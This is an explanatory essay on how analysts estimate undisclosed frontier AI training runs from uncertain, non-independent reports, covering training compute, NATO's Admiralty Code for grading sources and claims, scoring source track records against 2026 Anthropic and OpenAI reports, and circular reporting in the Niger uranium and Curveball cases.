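# Estimating undisclosed frontier AI training runs from uncertain and non-independent reports

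## What is an undisclosed training run, and what do reports about one contain?

An undisclosed training run is a computation that produces an AI model from data, where the developer has withheld at least one basic fact about the run: that it took place, how large it was, which hardware it used, where it happened or when. Developers of the largest models often withhold several of these. Journalists, officials and private analysts try to work out the missing facts from material ranging from securities filings to anonymous remarks. Many of their reports are uncertain, and some merely repeat others. Estimating an undisclosed run means using these reports to judge what probably happened and how much confidence that judgement deserves.

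### Training and compute

A large language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and training is the process of finding good values for them. Pretraining is the first stage and usually the largest. The model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text and code, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after every batch to make later predictions slightly better. Post-training then refines the model through finetuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens the behavior that earned high scores.

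Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, gave a simplified account of the sequence in November 2026. A developer builds a large computer, pretrains a model on it, and then uses other techniques to bring out the model's latent abilities. He added that new algorithms can blur the line between the phases. This makes reports harder to compare, because "the run" may mean pretraining alone in one account and everything up to release in another.

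The usual measure of a run's size is training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it performs. FLOP is an amount, while chipmakers quote speed in FLOP per second. Epoch AI, a research organisation with a public database of models, puts Meta's Llama 3.1-405B at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶. The V100, an older Nvidia chip, has a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second. At 30 per cent of that peak, a single V100 would need about 8,500 years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, so developers spread a large run over thousands of newer chips for weeks or months. A run on that scale needs buildings, electricity and contracts, which is why outsiders have any chance of noticing it.

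Even an honest figure depends on what is counted. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its database, counts pretraining compute, including that of any pretrained base model the developer built on, and puts finetuning compute in a separate column. A company that added all its post-training would get a higher but equally valid figure for the same model.

### Why size, chips and timing matter

Competitors want the figures because they show who is ahead. Hindustan Times, in *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, described pretraining metrics as trade secrets that developers typically guard closely. Pachocki published one of them, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token on average (lower is better). He acknowledged that it gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands.

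Small differences in timing also matter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei considers six weeks substantial in an industry where a few months often separate the leading US companies and Chinese models generally trail by six to twelve months.

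Regulators also care about size because some of them have written it into law. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP face extra obligations. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, observed that such laws largely rest on the assumption that more pretraining leads to more capability, and argued that progress from pretraining might be stalling. A stall now looks doubtful, since OpenAI's own measurements show pretraining progress accelerating steeply in 2026. Caputo's concern about using pretraining to measure capability holds up better, because Pachocki grants that step-by-step reasoning drastically raises a model's capabilities without improving its perplexity. A rule based only on pretraining would miss those gains.

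Chips matter to governments mostly because the United States restricts exports of advanced ones to China. A report about which chips a Chinese developer used is therefore also evidence of whether the restrictions work. In an older essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued that the Chinese company DeepSeek had come close to American models in some respects at lower cost, and that this made the controls more important. He runs one of DeepSeek's competitors, which may affect his view.

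Finally, forecasters use past runs to guess at future ones. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" once log-perplexity, the logarithm of the measure above, falls to about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's main test set. It was about 0.76 for a model that had begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics. To estimate when it will reach the lower range, forecasters need to know when the next large runs start and how big they are.

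### Three situations

In the simplest case, a developer releases a model but withholds the details of its training, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. The model's release shows that a training run took place, but the run's size has to be inferred. Epoch AI estimates it at 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with a probable range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶. It labels the estimate speculative and bases it largely on an earlier, smaller Anthropic model. Such cases are common. Epoch AI's list, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP, and for several of them the developers disclosed too little for a direct calculation. Another 22 models are probably below that threshold, but Epoch AI could not confidently rule them out.

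In a second situation, a model is finished or still in training, but the public cannot use it. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen unnamed sources for the claim that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell. Outside evidence supports the existence of such models. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems. Both companies also replied on the record, and Anthropic's spokesperson discussed the safety of keeping a model internal without disputing that the company does so. The article gives no information about the amount of compute, the chips or the buildings used to train these models.

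Claims about runs that a developer denies or conceals are much harder to settle. A denial is very weak evidence, because a company that wanted to hide a run would deny it just as an innocent one would. The developer may also disguise the traces that outsiders would look for, and the accuser may be unable to publish the evidence without revealing how they got it.

One model can fall into more than one of these situations. For example, a developer might release it openly, say nothing about its size, and deny a report about its chips.

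### What a report can be evidence for

A report about a training run may contain evidence on any of six questions: whether the run exists, who is carrying it out, how large it is, which chips it uses, where it is happening, and when. Evidence on one question often doesn't answer another, and much bad analysis comes from assuming that it does.

Some coverage of Anthropic's delay confused the start of pretraining with the model's release. Amodei announced a later start to pretraining, and the headline of Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, mentions only a training delay. But the summary attached to Johnson (2026), *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a delay to the model's release. HuffPost Greece, in *Anthropic*, also announced a release postponed to January in its headline, and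 mentioned pretraining only further down. A reader who relied on either would expect the release in the month when pretraining is due to begin. StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is misleading in a subtler way. It reproduces Amodei's passage accurately, but its title alone could lead a reader to think that a run already under way had halted.

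Spending figures can also mislead readers about a run's size. Mint, in *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, reported that Anthropic spent almost $9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. That company-wide total covers serving customers and running experiments as well as training, so it sets at most a loose upper limit on what any one run in that period could have cost. Long-term commitments set an even looser limit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's at roughly $800 billion, most of which has not yet been spent.

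Contracts for chips are more specific. *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, in Hindustan Times, reports that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion, over terms extending into 2029, for computing power from Nvidia chips, and expects to have the full capacity in December 2026. Pretraining of the next model should start a month later. The timing is consistent with training that model on SpaceXAI's chips, but Anthropic could just as well use them to answer customers' requests, and it also has an agreement to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon. The contract is therefore good evidence of capacity but weak evidence about any particular run. Under an arrangement like this one, the company that operates a data centre can also be different from the company that trains a model in it, and a photograph of the building would point to the operator.

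Capability is the other common stand-in for size. Better models have, on the whole, used more compute, so analysts can estimate size from capability when they have nothing else. These estimates are unreliable for individual models because a developer can also get a better model out of the same compute by improving its algorithms. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who thinks such efficiency gains account for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. OpenAI attributes its rapid pretraining progress in 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and compute together, and gives no split between them, so its published curve does not show how large the runs behind it were.

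### Kinds of report

Reports differ in what the people behind them could have known and in what they stood to gain:

- Company statements come from people who know the facts, and who want to impress customers, investors and lawmakers while telling competitors as little as possible.
- Legal filings draw on the same inside knowledge, but a false statement to investors carries legal risk, which gives the company a reason to be truthful and also a reason to be vague.
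- Leaked documents, as in the leak about Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, can show what a company believed when it was not addressing the public, though a draft may describe plans that later changed and a deliberate leaker chooses what to pass on.
- Unnamed insiders usually know one part of a project well and the rest by hearsay, and they talk out of worry, grievance or a wish to influence a decision (Mills's sources feared that executives would put profit before safety).
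- Unnamed officials may have access to intelligence or trade records that outsiders cannot check, and they often have a policy to defend.
- Analysts' models come from outsiders who combine public figures with assumptions; their reputation depends on accuracy, but a definite number also attracts more attention than an admission of ignorance.
- Physical traces such as power connections and new buildings are open to anyone with satellite images or planning records, and while a building has no motive, the person interpreting it may.

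The kinds overlap. Epoch AI acknowledges that its compute estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 rests on secondhand reporting about the length of the run and the hardware. The estimate is useful, but it cannot confirm that reporting.

Filings and public statements can overlap in the same way when one company is the only source for both. On 26 October, Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the US public. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary by Tech Trenches, points out that the filing mentioned a decision to delay pretraining a new base model "for more than a month" five weeks before Amodei's essay. The filing listed the delay as a risk for investors, while the essay presented it as responsible conduct. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did move something, given the legal exposure, but notes that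 nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when pretraining begins.

An analyst of a case like this has to make three separate judgements. The first is how good the source is. Anthropic has perfect access to its own schedule but also an obvious interest in how the delay looks. The second is how credible the particular claim is. The claim that the company postponed a run is quite credible, because it fits the earlier filing and a false claim would have been legally dangerous. The Admiralty Code, a grading scale from military intelligence, grades the source and the claim separately. The third is how probable the analyst's own conclusion is, and that conclusion often differs from the claim. For example, the conclusion might be that Anthropic will begin pretraining its next model in January 2027. Amodei said "at least" six weeks, and Johnson reports that he may extend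 the delay if safety and security progress does not satisfy the company by then. An analyst could therefore trust the source and fully believe the claim, but still think a January start is only slightly more likely than not.

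## How do analysts grade a source and its report?

Intelligence services have long used a notation to grade the source and the claim separately. Britain's Naval Intelligence Division, part of the Admiralty, developed it during the Second World War, and NATO later adopted it, so it is called both the Admiralty Code and the NATO System. An analyst gives each report a letter from A to F for the reliability of the source and a digit from 1 to 6 for the credibility of the information. For example, an analyst would give an A3 to a possibly true report from a completely reliable source.

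### The twelve grades

The definitions below paraphrase the text of STANAG 2022, NATO's standard for intelligence reports, as given in *Current Approaches to Automated Information Evaluation* by Ulicny, Matheus and colleagues.

| Grade | Label | When an analyst assigns it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | The source is tried and trusted, and the analyst can depend on it |
| B | Usually reliable | The source has served well before, but some doubt remains in particular cases |
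| C | Fairly reliable | Analysts have used the source occasionally and can place some confidence in it |
| D | Not usually reliable | The source has been unreliable more often than not |
| E | Unreliable | The source has a past record, and it deserves no confidence |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | Nobody has used the source before |
| 1 | Confirmed by other sources | The information certainly comes from a different source than what the analyst already had on the subject |
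| 2 | Probably true | Independence is not certain, but the number and quality of earlier reports make the claim likely enough |
| 3 | Possibly true | Confirmation is lacking, but the claim fits the subject's known pattern |
| 4 | Doubtful | The claim tends to conflict with the known pattern |
| 5 | Improbable | The claim contradicts earlier reports or conflicts sharply with the known pattern |
| 6 | Truth cannot be judged | The analyst has no basis for a comparison |

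Whether a claim is graded 1 or 2 depends on where the information came from, not on how strongly the analyst believes it. If five newspapers repeat one leak, the claim can get a 2 at most, and finding out who copied whom takes separate work.

The digits also mix corroboration with plausibility. Suppose two unconnected people report that a small, poorly funded company has trained the largest model in the world. The claim deserves a 1 because the sources are independent and a 5 because it conflicts with what is known about the company. The definitions don't settle which digit the analyst should assign.

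Other versions of the Code define the grades differently. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (Icard, 2024) gives a wording in which a 4 means that the claim is possible but that no other information on the subject exists. The first report of a run would therefore get a 4 under that wording, but a 3 or a 6 under STANAG 2022. Ulicny and colleagues mention a related military data standard under which "not usually reliable" means less than 70 per cent accurate over time. A source that is right 60 per cent of the time fits that description, but is too good for a D under NATO's definition. Organisations that exchange grades should first check that they are using the same definitions.

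### Why there are two characters, and why F is not a fail

NATO tells analysts to judge reliability and credibility independently of each other. The letter reflects the source's record, and the digit is based on how well the new claim fits with everything else the analyst knows. An engineer with a perfect record can misremember the number of chips in a cluster, and a habitual exaggerator can overhear something true. If an analyst writes 2 only because the source is a B, the digit adds no information, but a later reader will take "B2" for two separate findings that agree.

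A grade of F for a source or 6 for a report means that the analyst has no basis for a grade, though both come last on their scales and are easy to mistake for the worst grades. Analysts give an E to a source they distrust because it has been wrong, and an F to one with no history. They give a 5 to a claim that other evidence counts against, and a 6 when they have nothing to compare the claim with. An F6 report should barely change an analyst's opinion, but it should prompt a search for more evidence.

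Many sources on training runs are new, such as an engineer who talks to a reporter once or a forum account with three posts, which makes them hard to grade. Ulicny and colleagues point out that an analyst can infer nothing if every report is an F6. They also think it unreasonable to treat all new sources as equally suspect, since most people are comfortable making indirect estimates of an unfamiliar source's reliability. It would be odd, for example, to trust an unnamed engineer whose employment a newspaper has verified no more than an anonymous account, but both get an F under the rules, so an analyst has to explain the difference in words.

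### Do analysts keep the two scales apart?

The available evidence suggests that analysts mostly don't grade a source and its report separately. In 1968 Baker, McKendry and Mace studied the grades that American intelligence staff had given to reports in Army field exercises. By Icard's account of their data, the letter for the source matched the digit for the report (A1, B2 and so on to F6) in 608 of 695 graded reports, or 87 per cent, and 518 of those were B2. The letter was higher on its scale than the digit in 75 cases and lower in only 12. The staff never used 21 of the 36 possible combinations.

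Some of this may be justified, since good sources tend to bring true reports and the reports in an exercise may have resembled one another. But whatever the cause, a grade shared by three quarters of all reports does very little to help a reader choose between them.

Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, describes a follow-up in which Baker and Mace compared the grades given by officers on an intelligence course with the school's answers. The officers differed from the school about 15 per cent of the time on the letter and 49 per cent of the time on the digit. Baker and Mace also gave them a flow diagram of simple questions for choosing a grade, but it did not improve their grading.

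Samet's own experiment used 37 Army captains who were close to finishing a career course in military intelligence. They did the same written tasks twice, two weeks apart. He excluded another 12 officers for incoherent answers, so his results probably make the scales look somewhat better than they are.

In one task, the captains imagined that a computer fault had deleted either the letter or the digit from a report's grade, and estimated the probability of each possible missing character. Ten answered as though the letter and digit were unrelated. The other 27 expected them to match, for example by judging 3 the most likely digit for a C source.

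I wouldn't count that expectation as an error in itself, because an officer could judge the two characters on separate evidence and still correctly expect them to match more often than not. Samet similarly points out that, when nothing else is known, the reliability of a source is the best estimate of its report's accuracy. But when he asked the 37 captains, 24 said they could not truly make the two judgements independently, which is a more direct sign of trouble.

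The same task suggests that the captains misread F, the grade for a source whose reliability cannot be judged, by treating it much like the grade for an unreliable source. After Samet rescaled their answers to add up to 100, the 27 captains on average put the chance of a "confirmed" rating at 19 per cent for a "fairly reliable" source, 10 per cent for an unreliable source and 9 per cent for an F source.

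Samet then had the captains estimate the probability that an event would happen, given a report with each combination of grades:

| | 1 (confirmed) | 5 (improbable) |
|---|---|---|
| A (completely reliable) | 96% | 38% |
| E (unreliable) | 75% | 14% |

Across all 25 combinations, the captains' estimates fell by about 15 percentage points for each step down in the digit and about 7 for each step down in the letter. So the captains gave the claim roughly twice the weight of the source.

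The captains agreed closely on the order of the combinations (the average rank correlation between two captains was 0.89), but much less on what probability a grade meant. When Samet showed them single grades, their estimates for "fairly reliable" ranged from 40 to 80 per cent, as did those for "possibly true". A colleague can therefore use grades to decide which of two reports to take more seriously, but may attach a very different probability to a grade than the person who assigned it.

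Samet concluded that the Army should replace the pair with one number, the probability that the report is true based on all available information, and keep a separate record of each source. A small majority of the captains (21 to 16) also wanted a single scale.

### What happens when the grades conflict?

In *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments*, Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) studied how people interpret grades that someone else has assigned. They recruited 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 non-experts from Canada and the United States. Each participant saw six codes with no report attached, including A1, E5 and the two codes whose letter and number conflict most, A5 and E1. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how accurate, informative and trustworthy such information would be, and how likely they would be to use it.

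Analysts rated E1 information as more likely to be accurate than A5 information, but A5 information as more trustworthy, even though both questions were about the information and not the source. The difference in accuracy ratings was small. It disappeared in milder conflicts, such as A3 against C1, and non-experts did not show it. The preference for the better source on trustworthiness was more consistent, appearing in all three comparisons among analysts and in two of three among non-experts. Someone who asks a colleague whether a leak is "trustworthy" may therefore get an answer about the leaker, so it is safer to ask how likely the leak is to be true.

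Kelly and colleagues also asked most of the questions twice to see how consistent each person was. Under a new scoring rule, both groups were most consistent on moderate mismatches such as A3, and the analysts were least consistent on perfectly matched codes. An earlier study by Mandel and colleagues had found, as one would expect, that conflicting grades made people less consistent. But the scoring rule in that study tended to give smaller errors for ratings near the ends of the scale, which is where people put A1 and E5. The new rule removed this advantage.

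I would not rely on that last result, because the new rule mildly penalises extreme ratings and so might exaggerate the errors on A1 and E5. It is fairer to compare the conflicting codes, A5 and E1, with C3, a matched code in the middle of the scale. In the earlier study's data, people were more consistent on C3 than on A5 or E1, but only one of the two differences was statistically significant. It is still unclear whether conflict between the grades makes people less consistent.

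The participants saw only the codes, while a working analyst would also read the report and know something about the subject, so the experiment is limited evidence about real work. Still, the professionals did not do noticeably better than the public, which gives little reason to think that experience alone fixes these problems.

### Should analysts keep the Code?

Irwin and Mandel (2019), in *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production*, argue that such methods mask the subjectivity of an assessment when they should guide it. A B2 rating is one person's opinion without the reasons, even though it looks like an instrument reading. Irwin and Mandel want to replace rigid, all-purpose methods with flexible guidelines suited to the context, and they list questions that analysts could routinely ask themselves. For a report about a training run, suitable questions might include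 how the informant learned of the run and whether their job would have given them access to the fact they are reporting.

Icard proposes repairing the Code instead. In his system, the analyst starts with the credibility of the claim and then adjusts it for the reliability of the source. He justifies this by noting that officers already give more weight to credibility. Their current practice is a weak argument for the method, although it probably makes the system easier to adopt.

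I think there is a fairly strong case for keeping a simple shared scale, provided that analysts use it only for sorting. Samet's captains ranked the grades in nearly the same order, which is all that sorting requires. A fixed set of grades also lets a team count how often its B sources were right, which would be very hard with paragraphs of tailored reasoning. Baker and Mace's flow diagram showed that guiding questions are not a sure remedy, though their questions led to the existing grades, so this did not test what Irwin and Mandel propose.

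A reasonable compromise is to keep both characters of the grade and write a sentence explaining each. This takes a minute or two per report and addresses much of Irwin and Mandel's complaint. Analysts should record the probability of the event itself separately from the grade.

### How does a source earn its letter?

NATO's reliability grade reflects a source's past accuracy, so an analyst needs a record of that accuracy before assigning a letter. Ulicny and colleagues found it unclear how intelligence officers track this in practice, and suggested that they may keep a running score of statements that turned out to be true. Analysts of training runs can keep such a score too, because companies eventually disclose some of what they withheld. The analyst writes down each claim on the day it appears, with its source and what would settle it, and checks it when the developer publishes something.

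A few cases from 2026 illustrate the entries. In March, a misconfigured content management system at Anthropic exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) describes draft blog posts, apparently from this leak, announcing that the company had finished training a model more capable than any it had released. It also relays a report that OpenAI had finished pretraining a model codenamed "Spud". In October, Hindustan Times (2026) covered the Anthropic filing that disclosed the delay to pretraining.

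| Report | Claim | Later evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked Anthropic drafts, March | Anthropic has trained a new top model, Claude Mythos | Anthropic confirmed that it was developing and testing such a model | Right |
| "Spud" report, relayed by The Decoder, March | OpenAI has finished pretraining the model | None that dates the end of pretraining | Open |
| Anthropic's filing, October | The company has delayed pretraining by more than a month | Amodei's essay gave the reason and the new date | Right, on the company's own word |
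| Hindustan Times on the filing, October | Anthropic paused training and would later continue it | Amodei's essay: pretraining had been due to start in November | Wrong |
| HuffPost Greece on Amodei's essay | Anthropic has postponed the model's release to January | The essay itself: January is when pretraining should start | Wrong |

The Hindustan Times entry depends on the filing and the essay describing the same delay, which seems very likely. The newspaper's article also gave the correct version two sentences after the wrong one. Both wrong reports garbled an accurate document, so they should count against the outlet's record for relaying information, not Anthropic's record for supplying it, and it makes sense to score the two records separately.

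The claim that pretraining of "Spud" had ended by late March should stay open even if OpenAI releases the model. A release would prove that pretraining had ended, but not that it had ended by late March. Analysts who mark such claims as correct give their sources credit for a date that nobody has checked.

One leaked draft also got the model's name wrong. Anthropic had two versions of the same post, one calling the model Mythos and the other Capybara, and it went on to use Mythos. The company told Fortune, the magazine that broke the story, that both versions were early drafts.

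#### Failed reports are easy to forget

Confirmed leaks are remembered more readily than failed ones. Journalists mention a correct leak again when they cover the release, and the leaker has good reason to bring it up. When a rumored run never appears, there is usually no event that would prompt anyone to write about the rumor.

Selective memory can greatly inflate a source's reputation. Suppose an account makes ten claims about training runs and four are correct. A year later, people remember three of the correct claims and one of the wrong ones, so the account seems to have been right 75 per cent of the time instead of 40. Under NATO's definitions it should be graded D, but it might well be graded B.

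The five entries above have the same bias. Mythos is included because its leak became famous, and both failures are paraphrasing errors that were easy to check against a public document. None of the entries is a fabricated leak or a rumored run that came to nothing, so they are weak evidence of how common such reports are. Only a log that someone fills in before the outcome is known can correct for this.

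Short records are also weak evidence. A source that is right half the time has a one-in-eight chance of getting its first three claims right, if the claims are independent. Three successes might justify a C, but an A needs a much longer record.

### Two reports, graded twice

On the day the Mythos story broke, before Anthropic had replied, I would have given a grade of **F3** to the claim that the company had trained a new top model. I would have chosen F because nobody had used this batch of documents before. Icard's wording also covers whether a source is authentic, so under it an analyst who had checked that the files came from Anthropic's own system could argue for a C. I would have chosen 3 because the claim fitted the company's habit of training ever more capable models, but nothing else confirmed it.

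After Anthropic's reply, the grade becomes **C2**. The documents have now been right once, which justifies some confidence but not a B. The digit is 2 rather than 1 because the drafts and the spokesperson's statement both came from Anthropic, so the confirmation was not independent in NATO's sense. A 1 was not justified until people outside the company had used the model and could describe it themselves.

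Under STANAG 2022, analysts should also grade each item in a report separately where possible. The drafts described the model as far ahead of all others in cyber capabilities, but the spokesperson spoke only of "meaningful advances" in cybersecurity. Based on that reply, the claim about the model's lead stays at 3, even though the claim that the model exists now has a better grade.

Anthropic's filing starts higher, at **B3**. It gets a B because the company has inside access, faces legal exposure, and had been truthful about Mythos. The company's interest in how the delay looks rules out an A, and a strict reader could give it a C because so few of its claims have been settled. The claim gets a 3 because it fitted Anthropic's other precautions that year, such as pausing some of its higher-risk reinforcement learning, but nobody else had reported it.

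Amodei's essay moves the filing to **B2**. It adds dates and an explanation, which make it harder to believe that the delay was a lawyer's drafting error. The digit isn't 1 because the essay and the filing come from the same company. The letter stays the same because Anthropic repeating its own claim doesn't add to its record of accurate claims. Confirmation from someone outside the company who knew the original schedule could raise the digit to 1.

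### Access to one fact is not access to another

A person may know much more about some subjects than others, which a single letter grade for each source can't show. Whoever wrote the Mythos drafts, for example, apparently knew how the company planned to present the model and that it would be very expensive to run. That doesn't show the writer knew how many chips had trained it. If a later leak from the same team gave a figure for training compute, the accuracy of the Mythos leak would be a poor reason to believe it.

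The "Spud" report has a similar gap. According to The Decoder, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the model could "really accelerate the economy". A person who heard this could reliably report what Altman said without knowing whether the claim was realistic.

Another reason for caution, from Ulicny and colleagues, is that claims differ in scale. One source may correctly report that a man is in a café, and another that an army is about to invade. Each has one success, but the successes aren't comparable. Correctly naming an unreleased model is more like the café report. A source may need only a glimpse of a draft or a menu in an app to learn the name, while a company might share the size of a training run with only a few people.

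In 1975, Samet suggested a remedy, which was to rate a frequently used source's reliability separately for each kind of information it provides. For training runs, the natural categories are the six questions set out earlier, from the run's existence to its timing. A source could then be rated B on names and release dates but F on compute. Officials could be rated the same way, since they might have good records of which chips entered a country but no information about what a company did with them. This distinction matters for the reports about DeepSeek and Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

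## How can several reports turn out to have one origin?

Circular reporting occurs when a claim from one origin reaches an analyst by several routes and the analyst mistakes them for separate confirmations. In the purest form, the claim returns to the organisation that first circulated it. An analyst therefore can't give a claim NATO's top credibility grade before finding out where each report came from, which is often harder than judging whether the claim is plausible.

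### Four kinds of dependence

Reports are independent only if their errors are unrelated, and errors can be related even when nobody has copied anything.

| Kind of dependence | What happens | Can a reader see it in the published text? |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | One outlet repeats another's story | Usually, since most outlets credit the original |
| Shared origin | Two outlets use the same person or document | Often for a public document, rarely for an unnamed person |
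| Shared assumption or data | Two analysts put the same guess or dataset into their calculations | Yes, if both publish their methods |
| Shared motive | Several people stand to gain from the same claim | The interest often shows, but its effect on the claim doesn't |

A shared origin is hard to spot when the source is anonymous. Suppose reporters at two newspapers each quote "a person familiar with the matter" on the size of a training run. They may have spoken to two engineers or to the same one. Neither reporter will name the source, and they may not know whether they share one.

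Even careful analysts can make the same error if they share an assumption. Suppose two of them calculate a run's compute from the number of chips and the length of the run, and both assume that the chips achieved 40 per cent of their peak speed. If the true figure was 20 per cent, both estimates will be twice the actual compute. Their agreement would not be evidence about the chips' speed, because neither analyst measured it.

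People who share a motive may make the same claim without ever having been in contact. Three rivals of a company might each sincerely believe that it broke export rules, having accepted thin evidence because the conclusion suited them. Their interest doesn't make the claim false, but it means they could easily all be wrong in the same direction.

Strictly speaking, only copying and shared origins produce circular reporting. An analyst who has ruled out both still has to consider the other two before calling reports independent.

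### The Niger uranium papers

Two of the best-documented cases come from the American intelligence failure before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, because official inquiries later reviewed the files. One concerned Niger's supposed sale of uranium to Iraq.

In October 2001 the CIA circulated a report from a foreign intelligence service that Niger planned to ship several tons of uranium to Iraq. In February 2002 it circulated a more detailed report from the same service, including what the service said was the "verbatim text" of the agreement. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), the February report again cited a foreign government service but did not identify it as the same one. A reader outside the CIA could therefore have thought that the reports came from two services.

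The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the Pentagon, then turned the CIA's February report into a paper whose title stated flatly that Niger had signed an agreement to sell Iraq 500 tons a year. The Vice President read the paper and asked the CIA for its analysis, so the CIA was answering a question about its own report. Its analysts replied that the information came only from one foreign service. But in September 2002 the CIA approved a line for the President, which he never used in public, that left out this caveat and claimed Iraq had been caught trying to buy up to 500 tons.

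The papers behind the story surfaced in October 2002, when an Italian journalist gave copies to the US embassy in Rome. Because they arrived a year after the first report, they could easily have been mistaken for new evidence, but they were the source of that report. According to *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a presidential commission's 2005 report, the CIA eventually concluded that its earlier reporting was based on these papers and that they were forgeries, and in April 2003 it recalled all three reports it had received from the foreign service.

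#### What analysts could have checked

The forgeries were crude. The description of the agreement cited an out-of-date law and mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, immediately recognised the documents as forgeries. Its head told the Security Council they were fake on 7 March 2003, and the CIA agreed four days later, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*.

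American analysts could have discovered this sooner. A State Department analyst was suspicious as soon as the papers reached him, partly because they bore an odd embassy stamp. The same stamp was on an accompanying document that described a joint military campaign by Iraq and Iran against major world powers, which he found completely implausible. His office offered copies to other agencies on 16 October 2002, and one set ended up in a CIA vault. The Senate committee found that CIA analysts had not asked for copies at first because they believed they already had the verbatim text. That belief was a good reason to compare the papers with the earlier reports, since a match would have shown that they were the same evidence. Analysts could then have found that the evidence was bad by checking its dates against a calendar.

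There was an earlier chance to question the report in February 2002, when the US embassy in Niger noticed that it gave the country's annual uranium production as 4,000 tons, about 1,000 more than the mining companies said they had produced. Such an error should have prompted someone to ask how it got into a government document, even though it doesn't identify the source.

Another foreign service claimed to know of an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger in 1999. On 3 February 2003, the CIA asked it to confirm that the information had not come from a different service, and the service replied that the information was of "national origin". This made simple copying between governments less likely, but the service could still have obtained the same forged papers, or spoken to the same informant, on its own.

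#### The British disagreement

In his State of the Union address in January 2003, President Bush said that the British government had learned that Iraq had recently sought significant quantities of uranium from Africa. Lord Butler's committee, which reviewed British intelligence in 2004, called that statement well founded. It said that Britain had intelligence from several sources about an Iraqi visit to Niger in 1999, and that the British government did not have the forged papers when it made its assessment. The committee found the evidence that Iraq had actually bought uranium inconclusive.

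The distinction between seeking uranium and buying it is fair, since a real visit in 1999 is compatible with a forged contract for 2000. The argument about the papers is weaker than it sounds, because the CIA didn't have them either when it circulated reports derived from them. Because the British sources remain secret, outsiders can't tell how many origins there were. The CIA decided in June 2003 that, without the false documents, its other reporting was no longer enough to conclude that Iraq had pursued uranium abroad.

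### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

The claim that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories depended almost entirely on one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and passed the results to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. In October 2002 a joint assessment by the American intelligence agencies, called a National Intelligence Estimate, attributed the claim to "multiple sensitive sources".

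Three other people were behind the claim, but the commission found that each had supplied a single report. One took back his story in October 2003. Another was a known fabricator. The DIA had issued a warning about him in May 2002 but had not withdrawn his report, so analysts started using it again that July. The commission called the remaining source problematic too, though the details are classified. The phrase "multiple sensitive sources" was accurate as a count of people, but readers could not tell from it that about 97 per cent of the reports came from Curveball.

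A second foreign service was also receiving Curveball's reports, so two governments could have seemed to confirm each other. After the invasion, the CIA cited two captured trailers as proof of the program. When shown photographs, Curveball said that some components resembled those he had described, but he was in effect confirming his own account. Investigators later found that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

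The most useful check would have been counting the people behind the reports, rather than the reports, but even senior officials had not done it. James Pavitt, who ran the CIA's human intelligence operations, knew that Curveball was hard to handle but not that he was the dominant source, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*. One of Pavitt's division chiefs told the commission that a foreign official had warned him in autumn 2002 that Curveball might be a fabricator. The chief thought little of the warning at the time because he assumed there was other evidence and could not imagine that Curveball was "it".

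In a public response, McLaughlin (2005), the CIA's deputy director at the time, argued that anyone who heard such a warning should have immediately written it up as a formal notice. He had his own part in the affair to defend, but the point is sound, because people in other offices who are still counting the reports can't allow for a doubt they never hear about.

Analysts also had evidence that did not come from an informant. Satellite images of one site showed a wall across the path that Curveball said the trailers used. Two foreign services had pointed this out in 2001. The analysts set the images aside and speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive satellites. They should have given the images more weight than another detailed report from Curveball, because the images did not depend on his honesty.

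### How 50,000 "Hoppers" became 50,000 "H100s"

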